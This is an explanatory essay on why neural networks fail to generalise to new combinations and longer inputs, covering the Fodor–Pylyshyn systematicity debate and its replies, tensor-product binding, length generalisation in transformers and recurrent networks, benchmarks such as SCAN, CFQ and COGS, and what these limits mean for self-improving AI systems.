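# Systematic and length generalisation failures in neural networks, and what they mean for self-improving systems

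## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Generalisation is the network's performance on inputs that were not among those examples. Networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble the training examples. They are less reliable when an input combines familiar parts in a new way or is longer than anything in training. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how fundamental this weakness is. The question now also matters in practice, because some AI systems train on their own answers, rewrite their own code or help to build the models that replace them.

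Addition shows that neural networks can both fail and succeed at generalising to longer inputs. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), language models added 15-digit numbers with high accuracy when the numbers were written as English words, but failed at 20 digits or more. Their training text may well have contained spelled-out numbers of 15 digits, but is very unlikely to have contained the longer ones. Yet the rule for carrying a one is the same in the twentieth column as in the fifteenth. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) describes a result in which networks trained on 20-digit numbers reached about 99 per cent accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits when each digit came with a signal marking its place in the number. Changing how a network receives its input can therefore greatly increase the length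 at which it starts to fail.

### The training distribution and its edge

The training distribution is the range of cases that training draws on, together with how often each kind of case occurs. A case is out of distribution if it comes from a range that training did not cover. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred papers on language processing, defines this using two probabilities: p(x), the probability of an input x, and p(y|x), the probability of an answer y given that input. A test is out of distribution when either differs between training and test. When a model is tested on longer sums than it was trained on, only p(x) changes, because the inputs are new but the arithmetic is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A change in p(y|x) is a change in the task itself. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a review of software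 but positive in a review of mascara. Nearly all the failures discussed here involve covariate shift, and they are puzzling because the task has not changed. Experimenters usually create the shift on purpose, by training on everything below a threshold in some property, such as length, and testing on everything above it.

Many rules fit any finite set of examples. For instance, a network that has learned to add numbers of any length and one that has learned a method that works only up to 15 digits get the same marks on 15-digit sums. Ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trains on inputs paired with correct answers, assumes that test cases will come from the same distribution as training cases. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that it therefore does not necessarily favour strategies that also work on other distributions. Which rule the network learns depends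 on its inductive bias, meaning the tendency, created by its design and training procedure, to learn some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

### New combinations and longer inputs

Modern tests of generalisation draw on two terms from the philosophy of mind, systematicity and productivity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of neural networks as theories of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn called thought systematic because the ability to think one thing is connected to the ability to think structurally related things. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist might memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Productivity is the capacity to produce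 and understand an unbounded number of expressions from finite means, much as knowing how to add covers sums that nobody will ever have time to write down. It is more disputed than systematicity, since no speaker lives long enough to display it in full.

Machine learning made these properties measurable. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each present in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) uses simple operations on strings of letters, such as "sort", which puts the letters in alphabetical order, and "shift", which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, with z becoming a. Suppose training includes sort-then-shift and the test uses shift-then-sort. Sort-then-shift turns *zab* into *abz* and then *bca*, while shift-then-sort turns it into *abc*. A network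 that has learned each operation, and has learned to apply one after another, should get this right.

However, both orders turn *cab* into *bcd*, so a network could pass by doing exactly what it did in training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as new only if the overall mapping from input to output is new, and many older tests checked only whether the sequence of names had appeared before.

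Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs or outputs longer than any in training. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The string 0 1 1 0 1 contains three, so its parity is odd. A network might be trained on strings of 10 to 20 digits and tested on strings of 40, with the same symbols and the same rule.

"Longer" can mean several things, and a network may cope with growth in one sense but fail in another. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines length as the number of times some state changes. For parity that is the number of 1s, because a 0 changes nothing, so a 30-digit string with 25 ones is longer than a 30-digit string with 12. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) separates the length of the text from the number of reasoning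 steps, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) separates the length of a computation from how deeply its sub-problems are nested.

Length and systematic generalisation overlap a good deal. For a network trained on chains of up to three string operations, a chain of six is both longer than anything in training and a new combination. If the network fails, either could be the cause. The same problem arises with SCAN, a widely used set of artificial navigation commands. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) observes that longer outputs in SCAN typically have a more complex structure too. To separate the two, Pruthi and colleagues test new chains with the same number of operations as in training separately from chains with a different number. Parity is almost purely a test of length, while reordering sort and shift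 is almost purely a test of new combinations. Success at one kind of generalisation does not guarantee success at the other. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out that a system can be productive, handling endless new sentences, without composing them by systematic rules.

### Behaving systematically and explaining why

The literature often conflates whether a network behaves systematically with whether its design explains why it does. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) separates the two questions with a thought experiment about minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation such as loving. A mind that simply stored the four sentences as a list would behave perfectly systematically, but the list would not explain why all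 four were there, since a list could just as well have three entries. If every such mind had all four sentences, that would need an explanation. Analysing the sentences into two names and a relation provides one, because whatever can build aRb out of its parts already has what it needs to build bRa.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation of that sort. They accepted that one could build a systematic network. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs their objection, one could just as well build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so the general theory of networks does not explain why we never find minds like that. Their argument therefore does not predict a low test score, and a high score does not answer it.

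A test covers a finite number of cases, so even an engineer who cares only about behaviour needs some account of how the system reaches its answers to be confident about the remaining cases. A theorem about a type of network might provide this account, as might an inspection of what a particular network has learned. It need not be the account that Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured.

### Transformers, recurrent networks and chain of thought

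Current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on earlier ones. It computes a weight for each earlier position and mixes their contents in those proportions.

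Attention by itself carries little information about the order of tokens, which a model needs to distinguish 12 from 21. Designers therefore add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position or the distance between two tokens. Inputs longer than the training texts can cause problems here. If no training text ran past 20 tokens, the weights that handle a distance of 35 may have had no training at all, a possibility that Anil and colleagues raise.

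Another is the network's fixed depth. The network has the same number of layers for every input, so it carries out the same number of rounds of computation before each output token, however hard the problem. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights, and includes a program for adding two numbers that needs N + 2 layers when the longer number has N digits. A transformer that ran this program with only 17 layers would add numbers of up to 15 digits correctly but would have too few layers for longer ones. The *ALTA* program avoids this by applying one layer repeatedly, for as long as the sum requires, which standard transformers do not do. Other methods of addition may need fewer layers, but the same limit could affect any task in which each step depends on the one before.

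A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, takes in one token at a time and keeps a single hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed size. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the new token, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), using the same function f every time. For parity, the state need only hold one bit, which flips whenever a 1 arrives, so the thousandth step works the same way as the tenth. Keeping a running record of something that each new input may change is called state tracking. Recurrent networks have to do this because they cannot look back at earlier tokens. A transformer can consult all the preceding text at every step and work out the answer afresh. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives it less of a push towards learning one small update that it can repeat. However, recurrent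 networks train less efficiently, and anything they will need later must fit into the hidden state.

Chain of thought lets a transformer keep something like a running record by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. For the string 0 1 1 0 1, it can write the parity so far after each digit, 0 1 0 0 1, and read the answer off the end. Each token it writes becomes part of its input and gets its own pass through the layers, so the total computation grows with the length of the working. This eases the problem of depth, but part of the problem of length remains. Longer problems need longer working, and the model has to find the right digit and the latest running value in text that may be longer than any it was trained on. Some formats help with this. The one in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) puts a pointer to the relevant digit into each step.

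### Self-improving systems

A self-improving system is a system whose own outputs change its later behaviour. This happens in three main forms.

The simplest kind of self-improvement to describe is a model retraining on its own outputs. The model attempts a batch of problems, a check selects the answers that look right, and training on those answers changes the weights. A system can also keep its weights fixed and edit its scaffold, the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that notices it keeps submitting untested changes and adds a standing instruction to run the tests first. AI systems can also do some of the research that produces their successors, by writing training code, choosing data or running experiments, usually alongside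 people.

Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for something narrower. Their coding agent might go further and revise the rule it uses to select examples for its future training, which changes how it learns. It might also revise the procedure it uses to come up with such rules, and then use the new procedure in later rounds. They call a system recursive only if it takes this last step, and many self-improving systems do not.

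A model that retrains on its own answers gains most from problems slightly harder or longer than those it has mastered. An agent that edits its scaffold must then work with instructions and code that did not exist when its model was trained. A system that helps design its successor must work on a model that nobody has built yet, in projects that may run longer than any example it learned from.

A mistake on an unfamiliar case ordinarily affects only one answer. In a self-improving system, the mistake may enter the next round's training data or the next version's code, and affect cases the system used to handle well. Whether it does depends largely on the checks between rounds.

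### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can clarify what a design guarantees and what it leaves open, but experiments are needed to show how often actual networks fail. The cleanest experiments use small networks and artificial data, because the experimenter has made every training example and so knows that a test case is new. Experimenters cannot be sure of this with natural text. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) explains that a network trained on natural text may fail because the data lacked the relevant signal, or succeed through memorisation and heuristics. However, results from a small network and an invented language do not automatically carry over to a model many thousands of times larger.

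Theorems cover every network that meets their assumptions. Some theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and others describe what training is likely to find. The two can differ widely. A transformer with the compiled weights in *ALTA* adds numbers of up to 50 digits without error, while transformers that learn addition from examples often do poorly on numbers longer than those in their training data.

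Tests of large language models examine systems that people use, but outsiders seldom know what those systems were trained on, so a model that answers correctly may be recalling the answer from its training data. Failures are easier to interpret if the question was clear and the model had enough space to work out its answer, but these results go out of date quickly.

There are two kinds of evidence about self-improvement itself. The first comes from experiments where researchers know the right answers, so they can check after each round whether a system's errors are disappearing or accumulating. The second comes from records of AI at work inside AI companies, which show what happens at full scale. But people in these companies review much of the AI's output, and nobody repeats a project without the AI, so it is hard to tell how much damage any one weakness has done.

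## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and the replies to it

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple weighted units explain the mind. By 1988, many psychologists and philosophers who were unhappy with comparisons between the mind and a conventional computer had adopted it. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, that thinking consists of operations on symbols and that these operations depend on how the symbols are combined.

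### Representations with and without parts

Both sides agree that minds contain representations, which are states that stand for something in the world. A connectionist who draws a network and labels one unit "cup" means that the system represents a cup when that unit is active. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the two sides disagree about how representations relate to one another. In a connectionist theory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, one representation can only excite or inhibit another, while in a Classical theory it can also be part of another. For example, the mental symbol for "John loves Mary" contains the symbol for Mary, just as the written sentence contains the word "Mary".

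Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that infer A from A&B ("A and B"). The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The same rule lets it derive (A or B) from (A or B)&(C or D), even if it has never processed that expression before. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B", a node labelled "A" and a link through which the first excites the second, and it needs another link for each further inference. The label "A&B" contains the letter A, but the node has no such part, and the machine would run the same way if somebody swapped the labels.

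Connectionists could answer that their representations do have parts, since many networks spread a single representation over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the individual units need not mean anything, so spreading a representation over them does not give it meaningful parts. Another proposal was to treat the thought that John loves Mary as a set of features, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This fails when someone also believes that Bill hates Sally. The combined set, {John-subject, Bill-subject, loves, hates, Mary-object, Sally-object}, is the same for someone who believes that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. A connectionist could add more specific features, such as "John as lover of Mary", but would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

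### Productivity and the length of the tape

The oldest argument for symbols with parts starts from productivity. If people can in principle use finite means to understand an unbounded number of sentences, they must build the meanings of long sentences from the meanings of shorter pieces.

Nobody understands sentences of unlimited length. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits on memory and attention, and pointed out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This explanation requires a system's memory to be distinct from its program. The two are distinct in a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes on a tape according to fixed rules, because one can add tape without changing the rules. Adding units to a network, however, changes which units connect to which, and so changes the machine itself. They concluded that connectionist architectures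 cannot have an expandable memory and therefore cannot be productive.

This passage is an early version of the modern question about length generalisation, but its argument is weaker against newer designs. A recurrent network can read a longer input without extra units, and a transformer can use its chain of thought as added memory, somewhat as a Turing machine uses its tape. Neither has a Turing machine's unlimited storage, though, because the recurrent network's state has a fixed size and the transformer may not have learned to use text longer than its training examples.

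The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland rejected the premise that people have an unbounded capacity, or productivity, pointing to how badly people cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. Anyone can follow its long sentence linking a dog, a cat, a rat and the house, though each clause sits inside the one before. They accepted that people can't understand some nested sentences, but said that a sceptic about productivity would have to show that people can't understand any. Still, they knew that many connectionists would not grant an unbounded capacity, so they rested their case on systematicity, an argument that needs only short sentences everyone can understand.

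### The case from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that we do not find people who can think that John loves the girl but cannot think that the girl loves John. They took this to be a law about minds that needs an explanation. If the two thoughts share the same parts and the same way of combining them, anyone who can think one can think the other. If each thought were a single unstructured item, being able to think one would give no reason to expect the ability to think the other. They inferred that thoughts have parts, and hence that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where psychology describes it.

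Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think that systematic thought depended on language. An animal without it might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They were prepared to bet that such animals are rare, and that the exceptions have special explanations, such as an inborn response to the shape of a predator.

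Compositionality, in their sense, adds a claim about meaning: a word contributes roughly the same thing to every sentence in which it occurs. This explains why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John" but may not understand "quarks are made of gluons". Reasoning also depends on words keeping their meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that the representation of a word like "coffee" varies with its context and that the variants share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that no one had defined a kind of resemblance that would keep such inferences valid.

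Their last argument is about inference. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". A Classical mind uses the same operation for both, but a network with a separate node for each premise could just as easily have the first ability without the second. It could even infer P from premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not from those with two, four or six.

Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt length from this argument in a footnote. They would not have been surprised, or very interested, to find a mind that could handle a short inference but not a much longer one of the same logical type. A network that gets steadily worse as its inputs grow is therefore not a counterexample to systematicity in their sense, but a network that fails whenever the number of conjuncts is even would be.

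### Sixteen possible lists

Goodale and Mascarenhas's language has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, so it is easy to count what each theory permits. A list can include or leave out each sentence, which gives sixteen possible lists. Eight of them contain aRb, and only one of those eight contains all four sentences. If minds simply stored lists, storing aRb would not favour the complete list over the other seven.

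Now suppose a mind has a stock of names and a rule that any name followed by R and then any name makes a sentence. A mind that has aRb must have both names, so it has all four sentences. The only smaller languages the rule allows are aRa alone, bRb alone and the empty language, for minds that lack one or both names.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a mind might still store this tiny language as a list, since that is probably the most efficient method. Something else, such as the process that filled in the list, would then have to explain why every such mind has the full set.

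### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have structured representations. For example, one could wire a network to behave as a Turing machine and run a symbolic program on it. But they thought such a network would merely be the hardware for a Classical mind, and no more relevant to psychology than molecular physics is to geology. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, turned this into a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of cognition. If it explains systematicity through processes that respond to the parts of representations, it is at best a theory of how brains implement a Classical system.

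The 1988 paper left connectionists four options. They could insist on representations without parts, accept parts but keep association as the only mental process, offer their networks as theories of implementation, or try to explain only some mental processes, of which statistical inference seemed the best candidate. Smolensky looked for a fifth option, in which representations have structure but do not contain their parts the way a written sentence contains its words.

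### Binding roles to fillers

In Smolensky's proposal, a thought consists of roles, such as lover and beloved, and fillers, such as John and Mary. Each role and filler is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The network binds a filler to a role by taking their tensor product, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. It then adds the bindings together.

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role is (0.8, −0.6). This example leaves out the verb, which would need a role of its own. Binding John to the lover role gives four numbers: 1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.8. Four units, arranged in two rows, can hold them.

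| Content | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

Adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) whoever loved whom. The tensor products keep the two thoughts distinct and also let the network recover the lover. For "John loves Mary", it multiplies each row by the lover vector, number by number, and adds the results within each row. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the vector for John.

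This works exactly because the role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to each other. In *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of lecture slides on Smolensky's 1990 paper, Penn notes that with a different learning rule the role vectors need only be linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Either way, vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles. A third role needs longer vectors and therefore more units, which brings back the problem of adding memory without changing the machine.

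One of Fodor and McLaughlin's two main objections was that the symbol for John is not present in the sum. The four units hold 3, −1, 2 and 1, and no group of them is that symbol. A Classical symbol can affect what a system does next because it is physically there, and they argued that a constituent that exists only in the mathematician's analysis cannot do this.

The arithmetic suggests that this objection is too strong. Replacing each row (x, y) with (0.96x + 0.28y, 0.28x − 0.96y) turns the top row of "John loves Mary" into (2.6, 1.8) and the bottom row into (2.2, −0.4). The result is the matrix for "Mary loves John". The same fixed operation exchanges lover and beloved for any two people, without recovering either of them along the way. It is sensitive to the structure of the thought even though the parts don't exist separately in the network.

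Their other objection has proved harder to answer. In a passage quoted in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993), Fodor and McLaughlin said that the challenge had always been to show why minds must be systematic, not just that a network could be. Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but he could equally well wire one to represent aRb if and only if it represents an unrelated thought, such as zSq. The systematicity would then come from his choice of wiring, and connectionism would not have explained it.

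The exchange continued for years. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended tensor products as a way to account for systematicity without implementing a Classical system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, also rejected Smolensky's later claim to have solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode Classical trees.

### Chalmers's trained networks

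Chalmers attacked the original argument as well as the rejoinder. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with a network in which each concept has its own unit, show that it lacks structured representations, and say that spreading concepts over many units makes no relevant difference. But if their argument applies to all networks, it also applies to networks that implement Turing machines, and everyone agrees that those can have structured representations. Chalmers found nothing in the argument that exempts them. He compared it to a proof that life could not arise on any planet, from which the Earth is excluded only after someone mentions it.

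Fodor and Pylyshyn answer this in the 1988 text by defining a connectionist theory as one in which representations have only causal relations to one another. A network that implements a Turing machine therefore falls outside the definition. This makes their argument narrower than it looks, because it applies only to networks whose representations lack structure. Finding out whether a trained network is one of these requires examining it.

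Chalmers also trained networks to show that they could use a sentence's structure without first taking the sentence apart. His sentences had three slots with five possible words in each, which gave 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover it from them. Another learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive counterpart. After training on 75 pairs, it correctly converted all 50 remaining active sentences, and it did equally well in the opposite direction.

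A network that had memorised 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the other 50, so this one had learned something general. But the test was easier than it sounds, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences. The 50 test sentences were new only to the network that converted them, and all of them had the same form and length. Chalmers noted that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can do this. He offered the result as proof that such a network can exist, and said that it was not a model of how people learn.

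Chalmers replied to the demand for necessity by arguing that Fodor and McLaughlin were considering the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. The relevant question is whether brains that develop under normal conditions become systematic. A full connectionist explanation would therefore need to identify a property that makes any network systematic and explain how development reliably produces it. Chalmers thought that connectionists had found candidates for the property but had not explained how development produces it.

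Few people changed sides in this debate. Hadley examined six apparent counterexamples to the 1988 paper, two of which dealt with language acquisition. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several such models and reports that no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print that any of them explained systematicity.

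### Whether Classical systems must be systematic

The demand for necessity is also a problem for the Classical side, because a symbolic system can build sentences out of parts and still not be systematic. If the four-sentence language had a narrower rule that allowed only a before R and only b after it, a mind with that rule would have aRb and no other sentence, even though it would still build aRb out of parts.

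Goodale and Mascarenhas, who give a similar example, reply that Classical systems are systematic by default. The narrow rule is more complicated than the general one because it has to sort names into those that can go first and those that can go second, and a theorist would need a reason to add this sorting. That is a fair reason to prefer the general rule, but it does not show that a mind with the narrow rule could not occur in nature. Fodor and McLaughlin had asked connectionists to explain systematicity as a law. Hadley doubted whether any existing connectionist system could meet that standard if Smolensky's could not. A Classical architecture with a free choice of rules does not meet it either.

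According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the appeal to defaults and proposed a repair in 2014. Phillips and Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them, to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

The product, a standard construction in category theory, shows how a definition can rule out gaps. The product of the set of names {a, b} with itself is a set of sentences with two maps, one that gives each sentence's first name and one that gives its second. For any other set with two maps to the names, there must be exactly one map to the product that preserves both names. For example, another set might have a single member whose first name is b and whose second name is a. That member can't be mapped to any sentence if bRa is missing, and it can be mapped in two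 ways if bRa appears twice. Only a set that contains each of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb exactly once meets the condition.

A theory on which minds form products in this sense rules out a mind with only three of the four sentences, but it still has to explain why minds form products at all. Chalmers admitted much the same gap on the connectionist side, which doesn't explain how minds come to have the right property.

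### Doubts about the premise

Other critics denied that there was anything to explain. *Connectionism and the language of thought* notes that some connectionists declined the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) reports that some critics argued that thought is not systematic, while others said they could not understand the claim that it is. He defends the challenge by explaining what systematicity is.

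The claim that thought is systematic would be circular if "structurally related" thoughts were defined as those that share mental parts, because the argument is supposed to prove that thoughts have such parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn can avoid this because they distinguish the structure of what someone thinks from the structure of the mental state that represents it. Both sides can agree that "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" involve the same two people and the same relation, but they disagree about whether the mental representations have corresponding parts.

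Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not tell anyone that "kicked the bucket" means "died". Vocabulary is not systematic either, because someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a person might stumble over a sentence for irrelevant reasons, such as a bad experience with someone named Bill, but they treat this as a performance error that leaves the underlying ability intact.

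The basic observation about John and the girl is just as striking despite these exceptions, but they affect what kind of explanation is suitable. If thought is only mostly systematic, a theory on which it must be systematic predicts more systematicity than there is, unless the theory can explain away every exception. A learning process that usually produces systematic minds might then fit the evidence better.

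### What implementation contributes

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. The Classical position assumes that one can specify how the mind works without describing its hardware, as one can understand a computer program without knowing about the chips. They thought human thinking depends too closely on its hardware for that assumption to hold.

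Speed was one of their examples. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps in a task that takes less than a second. One method of addition subtracts 1 from the second number, adds 1 to the first, and repeats until the second number reaches 0. It is correct for every pair of whole numbers, but adding a million to a million would take a million rounds, and most people can do that sum in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had responded to such arguments by saying that nobody knows which brain events count as steps, and that symbolic processes can run in parallel. Chater and Oaksford answered that the limit would rule out many methods even if it were ten or a hundred times higher.

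Chater and Oaksford also pointed to generalisation by similarity. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If a network represents the two animals with similar patterns of activity, a change to its weights that affects one automatically affects the other. In a Classical system, somebody has to write down a rule for such guesses and all its exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn were unimpressed by appeals to similarity, because philosophers had for centuries criticised accounts of thought based on overlapping features. Similarity does not explain why a mind that can think aRb can also think bRa, and Chater and Oaksford do not claim that it does.

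Their reply still matters for predicting what a network will do, because two systems can implement the same rule for addition but stop working at different lengths. The compiled addition program from the previous section follows a correct rule, but it fails when a sum needs more layers than the network has. A purely Classical description of that network would give the rule but leave out where it fails.

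### What the argument implies for a trained network

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about a whole class of theories, but training selects one set of weights from a vast number. An argument about the whole class can't establish whether those weights add correctly or how often training finds weights that do.

The argument is more useful as a guide to interpreting a network's errors. If a network fails on scattered cases that are no longer or more complex than the ones it gets right, it is probably not applying a single operation to all of them. If it fails only as inputs grow, it may have the right operation but too little working space to carry it out. The remark about pencil and paper suggests testing this by giving the system more working space without changing its weights. If it recovers, a lack of space was probably the cause. Continued failure is less informative, because the system could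 have learned the wrong procedure or be unable to use the extra space.

Experiments can also address the lack of an explanation for how systematicity develops. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject Lake and Baroni's 2023 claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a special training method, partly because their work does not explain why the method should produce systematic behaviour. Chalmers expected such explanations to take a long time because psychologists understood so little about how minds develop. But researchers can train the same network hundreds of times, from different starting weights and on different examples, and record which conditions reliably make it systematic.

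## Experiments on new combinations of familiar parts

Almost thirty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, researchers began to build data sets to measure how systematically networks behave. Lake and Baroni introduced one called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). In SCAN, a network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 6 actions, and its grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation.

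Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent network. When they trained them on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best version translated 99.8 per cent of the rest correctly. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands gave about 93 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best accuracy was 20.8 per cent. In another test, they trained the networks on "jump" only on its own, but on every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look". The best version then translated 1.2 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" correctly.

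The same treatment of "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent. Unlike JUMP, the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of how to use it. But in a typical run, one network still made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". These errors suggest that the network had not learned a single rule for "and".

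The networks may have failed because nothing in their training data showed that "jump" worked like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it rose to 88.4 per cent. The networks learned from these examples, but they needed far more of them than would a system that already had a rule for "twice" and only had to learn what "jump" meant.

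*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also had doubts about their original splits. According to *Compositionality decomposed*, they and a colleague, Loula, designed new splits that rearranged words the network already knew well, as in "jump around right". The new splits gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the three still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

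### Questions about films and sentences about hedgehogs

A SCAN test set of unusual commands may also contain rare words or longer outputs, so SCAN's splits change several things at once. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, tried to vary only the combinations. Their data set, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a network must translate into database queries. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes "select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}". A program generated each question from a set of rules and recorded which rules it used. In a simplified example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then have to translate "Who produced Inception?"

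Keysers and colleagues use a number between 0 and 1, called compound divergence, to measure how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ. For each combination, they raise its share of the training set to the power 0.1 and its share of the test set to the power 0.9, and multiply the results. They add up these products and subtract the total from 1. Suppose a test set consists of two combinations in equal parts. If the training set includes only one of them, the divergence is 0.46. If the other makes up 1 per cent of the training set, the divergence falls to 0.13. The measure therefore depends much more on whether a combination occurs in training than on how often. To check that each individual part is about equally common in both sets, they use a similar measure with both powers set to 0.5.

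Three kinds of network, two of them transformers, got more than 97 per cent of CFQ right when the data was split randomly into training and test sets. When the two sets had similar parts but combined them as differently as possible, with a divergence of about 0.7, accuracy fell to between 14.9 and 18.9 per cent, even with about 96,000 training examples. Divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length accounted for at most 22 per cent. The networks often left part of the question out of their queries. For example, the best network dropped the condition that someone "executive produced" a film.

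The third benchmark, *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), tests whether networks can translate ordinary English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meanings. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula specifies that a hedgehog did the eating and the cake was eaten. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but in the test it occurs as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". COGS has 21 such gaps between training and test, each with 1,000 test sentences. A transformer and two recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training, but only 16 to 35 per cent on the sentences that tested these gaps.

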